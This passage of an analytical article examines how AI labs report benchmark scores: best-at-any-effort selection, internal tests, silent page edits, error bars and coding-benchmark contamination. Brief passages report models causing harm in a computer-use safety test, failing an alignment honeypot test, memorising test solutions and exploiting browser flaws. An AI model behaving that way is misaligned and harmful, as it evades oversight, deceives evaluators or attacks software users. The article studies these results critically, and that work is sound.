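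OpenAI left the cells for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 empty on three life-science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. That is reasonable, since counting refusals as wrong answers would measure Anthropic's safeguards more than its models' knowledge of biology. But the cells for Opus 5 and Gemini in the same rows are also empty, and OpenAI does not explain why in the footnote.

### Who ran the other labs' models

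OpenAI does not say who ran the tests for most of the 71 rival models' scores. Among the exceptions, Artificial Analysis produced the scores for its own two indexes, and OSWorld's creators ran Opus 5 on their benchmark. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, and presumably on its internal tests too, because nobody else has them.

When one lab runs every model, it can use the same procedure and the same grader for all of them, but it knows its own model better than a competitor's and has little reason to search for the prompt that suits the competitor best. OpenAI took some care to avoid favoring its own model in the main safety comparison, which measures how often a model causes harm while operating a computer. It ran every model in a simple, generic harness instead of its own product, and left out the extra protection its customers normally have. Astra's rate of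 bad outcomes was 2.4% without that protection and 1.8% with it, while Fable 5.1's was 9.5%. OpenAI warns that the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed.

OpenAI was less consistent about scores from modified tests. Anthropic had changed both OSWorld and BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, before testing Fable 5.1, and described the changes in its system card. OpenAI accepted the Claude scores from the modified BenchCAD and added a footnote. For OSWorld, it used only scores from the official version, which left Fable 5.1 without an OSWorld score. Either policy is defensible, but a reader who doesn't check the footnotes would assume OpenAI applied one policy throughout.

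It is hard to know which model the BenchCAD changes favoured. If Anthropic removed faulty tasks, its models probably scored higher than they would have on the original, and Astra's lead of 11.6 points over Fable 5.1 may be too small. If Anthropic made the test stricter, the lead is too large.

A lab can also give its own model extra help. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message asking for clean code and no unnecessary files. OpenAI says the message resembles one in its Codex product and was not optimised for the test. The two settings OpenAI changed on ARC-AGI-3 had a far larger effect than this message.

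### The best score at any effort

OpenAI states below the table that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". If a model scored 70% at medium, 74% at high and 73% at max, the table would show 74% without the effort level.

Taking each model's best result across effort levels has a sensible purpose. The names of effort levels don't match across labs, so comparing every model at "high" would not be fair either. Using the best result also avoids penalising a model that overthinks at its highest setting.

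A table that prints only a model's best score doesn't show developers how much worse the model may do at its default effort setting. With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at medium effort, its default, was 1.5 points below its best. With the standard harness, the gap was 24.1 points. The best score from several runs also tends to include some luck.

OpenAI does not explain how the rule applies to other labs' models. It could have tried every level for a model it ran itself, but when it copied a score, it could choose only from results others had published. A table can therefore compare one model's best score from five attempts with the only score available for another.

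OpenAI got these scores by testing its models in a research environment or through the API, not in ChatGPT. It notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers because its instructions and tools differ. This hardly matters for developers, at least when OpenAI used the API, but for ChatGPT subscribers the scores are approximate.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports an OSWorld result more usefully, by including the time per task. In its simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A buyer can see that Astra was both better and faster, and can decide whether 40 minutes is acceptable. The table contains only the two percentages.

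### Tests that the lab built itself

OpenAI labels eight of the 40 rows internal and, in the post's text, describes a ninth test, the recent version of ExploitBench, the same way. Labs have good reasons to write their own tests, since public benchmarks leak into training data and few resemble customers' daily work, such as moving a company's records to a new database. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks or check whether the lab also trained the model on very similar ones.

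Astra beats Sol on all eight tests. It gains 21.2 points on database migration but only 2.6 on design tasks and 1.9 on MedChemBench, a chemistry test. The small gains are mildly reassuring, because a lab that built or selected tests only to make its new model look good would probably have left those two out. Only four of the eight rows include a score from another lab.

How a lab selects the tasks can also determine which model does badly. OpenAI says it chose the tasks in its computer-use safety test because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, but it does not say in the post which models it used to find them. If OpenAI collected tasks on which Sol had already misbehaved, Sol would be almost certain to score badly, and a new model would look safer even if it just had different weaknesses. Sol has the worst rate in the row, 22.0%, which could be because it is the least safe of the five models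 or because OpenAI used it to choose the tasks.

OpenAI built the recent version of ExploitBench in case Astra had seen the original's software flaws in training. It is the best example of a lab making the tests in its own table harder. The new version's 20 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and cover 13 releases of Chrome. OpenAI published Astra's 39.0% on the new test beside its perfect score on the original, although advertising only the perfect score would have been simpler.

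OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to turn into a full attack under the rules of the test, so a score of 39.0% may be better than it looks. With only 20 flaws, one attempt at each would give a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI probably made several attempts per flaw and averaged the results. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which the score doesn't reflect.

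Fresh tests have drawbacks too. No other lab's model has a score on this one. It will also become outdated quickly, because the next model's training data may include the flaws from June to August. OpenAI will then have to build another set, and to show progress it must rerun older models on each new set, as it did with Sol.

### How the November launches compare

Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 is much shorter. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) counted 14 benchmarks in it, comparing Fable 5.2 with two other Claude models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Seven rows lack a score for Astra or Gemini. Fable 5.2 trails on two benchmarks. Gemini beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5.5 has a higher Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, by 1800 to 1785. OpenAI's September table had no Google score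 for AutomationBench.

Anthropic also chose two tests on which Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance jobs, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and on simulated robotics it rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Neither test was in OpenAI's table for Astra. Both labs may well have picked tests that matter to their customers, but a reader can't use one lab's table to check the other's claims when the tests are different.

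Vonk states that Anthropic measured every score in the table itself, but that is probably too broad, because AA-Briefcase belongs to Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own ratings. Vonk's other warnings are more useful. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that its own tests found the new model roughly as good as Opus 5.5 at finding software flaws, and that the much higher counts came from one tester's audit. The footnote suggests that Anthropic was not trying only to impress readers.

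Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents some of its most striking evidence outside the benchmark table. It opens with a list of achievements, including a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Vonk points out that the chart comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on this task uses a single run per model. Because a computer can check the result, one run is enough to prove that Fable 5.2 can do the task, but not to show how often it would succeed or how much better it is than Opus 5.5.

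OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol eight days later was largely about cost. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports several comparisons of both score and cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

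Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so that twentyfold difference can't come from the basic token prices. Fable 5.2 must have processed far more tokens, and the number depends heavily on its effort level. Anthropic advises developers to start at high effort. If OpenAI used a result at max effort, a comparison at high effort would probably show a smaller saving, and perhaps a different gap in the scores.

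| Launch | Rival models | Effort or cost behind the scores | A note that changes the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Three from Anthropic, one from Google | Best result at any effort level, which the table does not name | Some Claude scores come from a modified test |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | One from OpenAI, one from Google | On one coding test, scores at two effort levels with a relative cost | High counts of software flaws come from one tester's audit |
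| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Fable 5.2 | Relative cost on several tests | Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam excludes nine tasks |

Fable 5.2 had handed over to a weaker model on the nine tasks, so the two models' scores cover slightly different sets of tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for mentioning this. Reporting costs next to scores also clearly improves on the September table, because a lab can't as easily win a row just by spending more.

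The choice of tests changed between OpenAI's two launches. Of the six benchmarks Newsroom America mentions from the GPT-6.2 post, only Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 were in the September table under the same name and version. FrontierCode had moved from version 1.1 to 2.0. Fable 5 scored 53.5% on the main part of version 1.1, and Fable 5.2's best score on version 2.0 was 49.1%. A reader who missed the version number could conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse at coding.

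### Pages that change after launch

A lab can edit its launch post at any time. In the launch-day copy of the Astra post, OpenAI promised access through its API and AWS, and a later copy adds Microsoft Azure. OpenAI also changed Sol's ExploitBench score after publication and later restored the original figure.

Copies of the post differ on at least one other score. In the English version, Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, the same as Fable 5.1. In the Filipino version, OpenAI gives it 90.2%, which would put it ahead of its successor. Astra leads with 97.6% in both versions. The two scores for Fable 5 probably differ by one problem, because every score in the row except Sol's matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, and 36 and 37 correct answers would give these two percentages.

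The Filipino figure could be an older score that OpenAI later corrected in English, a newer score, or a leftover from a draft. Translations of the post contain draft text. The Hong Kong version still has the placeholder "[WITH LINK]", and its footnote on the recent ExploitBench is number 2, rather than 14 as in the English version. OpenAI seems to have added most of its footnotes after that draft, so many of the disclosures readers need to understand the table came late in its preparation.

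Vellum quotes another row, Terminal-Bench 4.0, differently. Citing OpenAI's table, it gives 57.7% for Astra, 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the English and Filipino copies both give 57.9%, 52.6% and 44.5%. A revision by OpenAI is more likely than three separate copying errors by Vellum in one row. If OpenAI did revise the row, it raised a rival's score by more than its own and left the order of the models the same.

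None of these differences changes which model has the best score in any row. But the launch post has no record of its changes, so a score quoted correctly in September may not match the one a reader finds there in November.

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions to the alignment section on 9 September, six days after publication. OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and explained how one of them, the honeypot test, was related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It added that a test with no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In the launch table, Astra has a perfect 0.0% on the honeypot test and Sol has 48.2%. Readers who saw that score on launch day did not have the later explanation, and nothing in the table's footnotes would have led them to look for it.

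## When is a difference between two scores larger than chance?

On the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%. Both scores would have differed slightly with another set of equally hard tasks, or with the same tasks run on another day. Astra's 1.4-point lead is good evidence that it is the better model only if it is large compared with these chance variations.

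### The error in a single score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from all the tasks its makers could have written. Readers usually want to know how good a model is at a kind of work, and the particular tasks are only a way to estimate this.

Suppose a model passes a randomly chosen task with probability *p*, and each task scores 1 or 0. The average score is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², and this simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

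standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, DeepSWE's leaderboard uses four attempts at each of its 113 tasks. For a single attempt per task, the formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points for Astra and 4.2 for Sol. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.1² + 4.2²), or 5.9 points. Astra's lead is about a quarter of that. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 80% of the time.

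The same calculation works for other rows of OpenAI's table. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the benchmark has 66 tasks, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that GPQA Diamond has 198 questions.

| Comparison | Tasks | Lead in points | Standard error of the lead | Lead ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1: Astra over Sol | 113 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
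| Terminal-Bench 4.0: Astra over Sol | 66 | 20.6 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond: Astra over Claude Fable 5 | 198 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

By convention, a lead is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in twenty. Only Astra's improvement over Sol at command-line work meets this threshold. DeepSWE would need about 7,700 tasks for a 1.4-point lead to be significant.

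A lead that fails this test may still be real. Similarly, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the GPQA scores that labs reported for their top models and its own. That is good evidence that the labs didn't grossly exaggerate, but a comparison on 198 questions could easily miss scores inflated by a point or two.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled when he accounted for the questions being grouped by passage. Grouping matters much less for DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks come from 91 software projects.

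### Four attempts per task

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the chance variation in a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, and prediction noise, which arises because the model can answer the same task differently on each attempt. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only prediction noise.

Suppose a model always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 12%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 28% on any attempt. Its expected score is 74%. With 113 tasks, the standard error is 4.1 points for one attempt per task and 3.5 for four. A thousand attempts per task would reduce it only to 3.3, because the sample would still contain only 113 tasks. Treating four attempts at 113 tasks as 452 independent tasks would give an error of 2.1 points, which is much too small.

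Prediction noise is still large enough to reverse many published rankings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings for randomness. It repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

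Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the typical level of noise they found, a tester needs nine runs per model to detect a two-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Those runs would show which model is better on these 500 tasks, but not on a new set. The models they tested are well behind the frontier, and the strongest was more consistent than the others, so a model like Astra may need fewer runs.

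Labs rarely report the uncertainty in their scores. OpenAI's table for Astra has no error bars. Miller called Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 a notable exception because it included simple confidence intervals, though he judged some too narrow and others too wide. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that collects scores and their origins, notes that Anthropic averaged its DeepSWE result for Claude Fable 5.2 over five trials and that the Chinese company Meituan averaged its own model's result over three. The number of trials is useful to know, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

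Benchmark owners do better, but their error bars are easy to misread. DeepSWE (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 70% ±4, GPT-5.5 at 67% ±6 and Kimi K2.7 Code at 31% ±1. Epoch AI describes these margins as run-to-run confidence intervals, so they leave out the error from the choice of tasks, which is about 4 points for Kimi. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Astra at 87.4% ±1.8 on 89 tasks. A single run of 89 tasks would have an error of 3.5 points, so this margin probably also leaves out most of the error from the choice of tasks.

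Repeating a score in several places does not add evidence. According to LLM Reference, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, lists Astra at 74.1% on its own leaderboard, and Epoch AI copies its data from there. OpenAI's table has the same figure, probably from the same runs. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes the same point about forecasts of AI progress. Of the 71 quantitative results in its sample, 52 came from one measurement programme, and Costa warns against treating them as independent replications.

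### Comparing two models task by task

Both models faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The error of 5.9 points was calculated as if the errors in the two scores were unrelated. A paired comparison removes the shared effect of task difficulty by using only the tasks on which the models' results differ.

Suppose each model attempts the 113 tasks once. Both solve 74 of them and neither solves 21. Astra alone solves ten and Sol alone solves eight, so the totals are 84 and 82. The 95 tasks on which they agree don't help show which model is better. Comparing the models task by task lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.9 to 3.8 points, and it now depends mainly on the 18 disagreements.

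Astra's ten wins out of 18 are still about what a fair coin would produce. It would need 14 wins to pass the usual test, which would put it almost nine points ahead. The error in the lead falls as the correlation between the two models' results rises. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the error would be 1.9 points for single attempts, which is larger than a lead of 1.4 points.

Miller recommends paired comparisons because they require no extra testing when both models have attempted the same tasks. But they do require each model's result on every task, and a launch table contains only totals. Datacurve lets anyone browse the individual attempts behind its leaderboard, so outsiders can make paired comparisons between the models it tested. However, LLM Reference traces Sol's 72.7% to OpenAI's July launch table, so outsiders can't pair that score with Astra's.

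### Choosing the highest score

OpenAI publishes each model's best result at any effort level, which favours scores raised by chance even if every score is accurately reported. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort levels, and the scores' errors are independent, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The highest score would then be, on average, 1.16 standard errors, or 4.8 points, above the true value.

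The bias is smaller than 4.8 points because all five levels face the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all five scores together and doesn't affect which is highest. If the model has the same chance on each task at every level, the scores differ only because of prediction noise. With the mix of tasks described earlier, that noise is 2.5 points for one attempt per task, which reduces the bias to 2.9 points. With four attempts per task, the bias is about 1.4 points, the same as Astra's lead over Sol.

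In practice, some effort levels are better than others. LLM Reference lists a July 2026 sweep by Anthropic in which one model's DeepSWE score rose from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at max effort. When one level is clearly better than the others, luck affects the choice less, so the bias is smaller. Some of the bias also cancels out when a table treats two models the same way.

Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because the model ranked first out of many is there partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this "winner's curse". They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, reranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to what it would be at the benchmark's full size. Because every model is scored on the same tasks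 in each sample, the method accounts for luck that the models share.

On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries in their data, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. They could not clearly separate the top 13 entries. The effect was largest on small benchmarks. On a LiveBench test with 50 tasks, the correction was 3.9 points, and 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier. To check the method, they picked the winner using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

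Xu and colleagues also found that seven of the 13 new records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points, so "state of the art" often means a lead too small to identify the better model. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous record was inflated too, though perhaps by less, since there were fewer entries at the time.

### Solving a task once, sometimes or every time

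Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and the best way to estimate it is to average the results of several attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In best-of-*k* selection, the model makes *k* attempts and software or a person chooses one to submit, so the result also depends on how well they choose.

The model with a 74% score and an even chance on 28% of tasks would have these results with four attempts:

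| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 74% |
| Pass@4 | 86% |
| Best of 4, chosen at random | 74% |
| Best of 4, with a correct attempt chosen in 80% of mixed cases | 81% |
| All four attempts succeed | 62% |
| The highest-scoring of four complete runs | about 77% |

Mixed cases are tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. Pass@4 matches what a customer would get only if something, such as a reliable set of tests, can always identify a correct attempt. The last row is a lucky estimate of pass@1, and a lab should not report it as the model's normal performance.

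Some models are much less consistent than this one. Bjarnason and colleagues measured one that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The last figure matters most to a firm that lets an agent work unsupervised.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@*k* also shows whether a model's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four attempts. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated on tasks it almost never solves, and further attempts would have helped little.

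### Computers, providers and graders

The standard error does not account for mistakes in how a tester runs or grades a benchmark. Adding tasks does not reduce the effect of these mistakes, because they can push every result in the same direction.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness, under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no resource limit, only 0.5% failed for that reason, and the model scored six points higher than under the strictest setting.

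Giving the model up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points because the model could install large packages and run memory-intensive tests. A model that writes efficient code would gain less from a bigger computer, so resource limits can favour one model over another. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

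Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when it is busy, but it has not measured this formally. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the test conditions are known and match. Three points is too low a threshold for a benchmark with 66 or 113 tasks, where the choice of tasks alone can produce larger differences.

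Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0 and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did, after using more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.

The company that serves a model can affect its score even more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the best and below 40% with the worst. Some providers rejected requests or returned empty or unfinished replies. One provider did not receive the correct effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers. It normally avoids this when it publishes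 scores, so a careful tester should see smaller differences.

Excluding failed attempts can also distort a score. OpenAI once reported results for only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set. DeepSWE excludes failures caused by providers but counts timeouts as wrong. It also lost 73 of its 2,260 trials of Claude Fable 5 when the US government's order in June cut off access to the model.

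Graders make mistakes too, especially when they are language models. Costa cites evidence that the same answers can receive different scores from different model graders. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and two graders each reject 5% of correct answers, but one accepts 15% of wrong answers and the other accepts 5%. The first grader would give the model a score of 63% and the second 59%. The ranking of models stays the same if a grader errs at the same rates for all of them, but it can change if the grader favors one model's style. A larger test would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

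Such changes can occur even with automatic tests. DeepSWE version 1.1 kept the same tasks but repaired some unreliable tests and began grading the submitted code in a separate, clean environment. Of the ten configurations run on both versions, eight had scores that changed by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Some of these changes were probably prediction noise, because the models also attempted the tasks again.

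### Scores near 100%

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of it. In OpenAI's GPQA Diamond row, the six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions. Even the highest and lowest scores are too close for a simple comparison to show that they differ by more than chance.

Small differences between high scores can matter a lot in practice. A model that scores 98% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96%, which could halve the work of checking its answers. But an unpaired comparison would need about 560 tasks for that two-point lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

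On a small benchmark, even a large lead can be inconclusive. Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36. If each model made one attempt, the strongest evidence for Astra would be that it solved every problem Fable did and four more. Even then, if two equally good models differ on four problems, there is a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four.

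The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero for a score of 100%. A model that passes all 50 tasks in a test could still fail about 6% of similar tasks. The gap between Astra's 100% and Sol's 78.5% on the original ExploitBench is clearly larger than chance, but a better successor to Astra could not score higher.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models and concluded that small gaps between top models are often noise. Labs still report tests on which top models score close together. The 2025 AIME mathematics exam appeared in results for 61 of the models, more than Humanity's Last Exam, which had much more room left for improvement.

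A benchmark can still distinguish the leading model when that model's score is very high. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service test, the best of seven models scored 98.25%, and Xu and colleagues could separate it from the rest because no other model was close. Terminal-Bench removes a task as saturated only when every model in the latest generation of each family solves it five times out of five, and only two tasks met that standard for version 4.0.

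## What do coding scores say about real software work?

Even a lead on a coding benchmark that is too large to be chance shows only that one model's code passes the benchmark's checks more often than another's, not that it is more useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

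### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also records every change. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their repositories, users report bugs as issues. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software issues. Each task starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python repositories, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the original fix. The grader applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the second passed both times. The model solves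 the task only if every test passes.

The method takes little effort and uses faults that real users reported. But programmers wrote the tests to check their own repairs, so the tests can reject other repairs that work. In one task, the model has to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails the tests.

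Other tests check for fixes that the issue doesn't mention. For example, a programmer fixed three faults in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a single pull request. The benchmark gives the model a description of only one fault but tests all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the new version became a standard part of the results tables published at model launches. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

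OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, like the one that required `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they were too wide, like the SymPy test. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked for their difficulty, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those may be difficult rather than impossible, and a strong model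 might infer what the tests require from the style of the surrounding code or reproduce the original repair from its training data.

OpenAI found good evidence that models have memorized some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its solution from only the task's ID.

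Contamination is the presence of test problems or solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid in these coding tests because labs train on public code, which includes the solutions. Contamination also makes faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires the code to use a name that the task doesn't mention, a model that has seen the original fix can pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it will fail.

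The questioning shows that models have memorized some of the answers, but not how much this raises their scores. GPT-5, which was used to elicit the solutions, had access to them, although OpenAI checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, and anyone can check the examples against the published fixes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

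### The coding tests labs cite now

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Recent scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Past changes to real projects | Hidden tests | Claude Fable 5: 80.3% | Many faulty tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line jobs | Hidden tests | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9%; Claude Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Instructions leave little to infer |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects | Hand-written checks of behaviour | GPT-6 Astra: 74.1%; Claude Opus 5: 73.7% | Top models are close together |
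| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tasks by maintainers, from their own projects | Tests, rules and AI reviewers | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Private tasks, owned by a company with its own model |

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer, and no model could recite a complete solution. The recommendation did not last, and in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate holds for the tasks Anthropic ran, only about 70% of them were sound, so Fable 5's score of 80.3% must include broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

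Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro and reported 8% false positives (wrong code that passes) and 25% false negatives (correct code that fails). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* adds that the graders were wrong on about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. These figures are consistent only if the 8% and the 25% are both shares of all the attempts reviewed. In that case, the models' scores on those attempts were 17 points too low, because more correct code failed than wrong code passed. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark and had an incentive to find faults, but OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, and its own estimate is nearly as bad.

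DeepSWE avoids the most obvious source of contamination by using newly written tasks whose solutions were never submitted to the projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says that the examples come from private code bases, but Epoch AI's more specific account describes the 91 repositories as open source. If they are open source, a model may know the projects well from its training even if it has never seen the solutions to the new tasks. The protection will also weaken over time, because a lab that collects training data from the web could pick up working solutions from the attempts that Datacurve publishes.

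The tasks are also larger. Datacurve's reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro. At its launch, DeepSWE clearly separated the leading models, with GPT-5.5 sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor. By September, Astra, Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 72.7% and 74.1% in OpenAI's launch table.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 still separates the leading models, but it tests a different skill. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench task, which is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists what the new version must handle and what it can ignore. It also describes the hidden grader, which first compares the results with the original library's and then requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast on average. Most programmers could not do this, but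 the instructions are also more complete than those most employers write.

The models' scores are much closer on the older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's launch post for its own coding model, reports 92.8% for SWE-2, 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for Astra. On version 4.0, SWE-2 scores 27.3%, less than half of either rival's score. A buyer who saw only the older test would have thought the three models roughly equal at command-line work.

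### Would a maintainer merge it?

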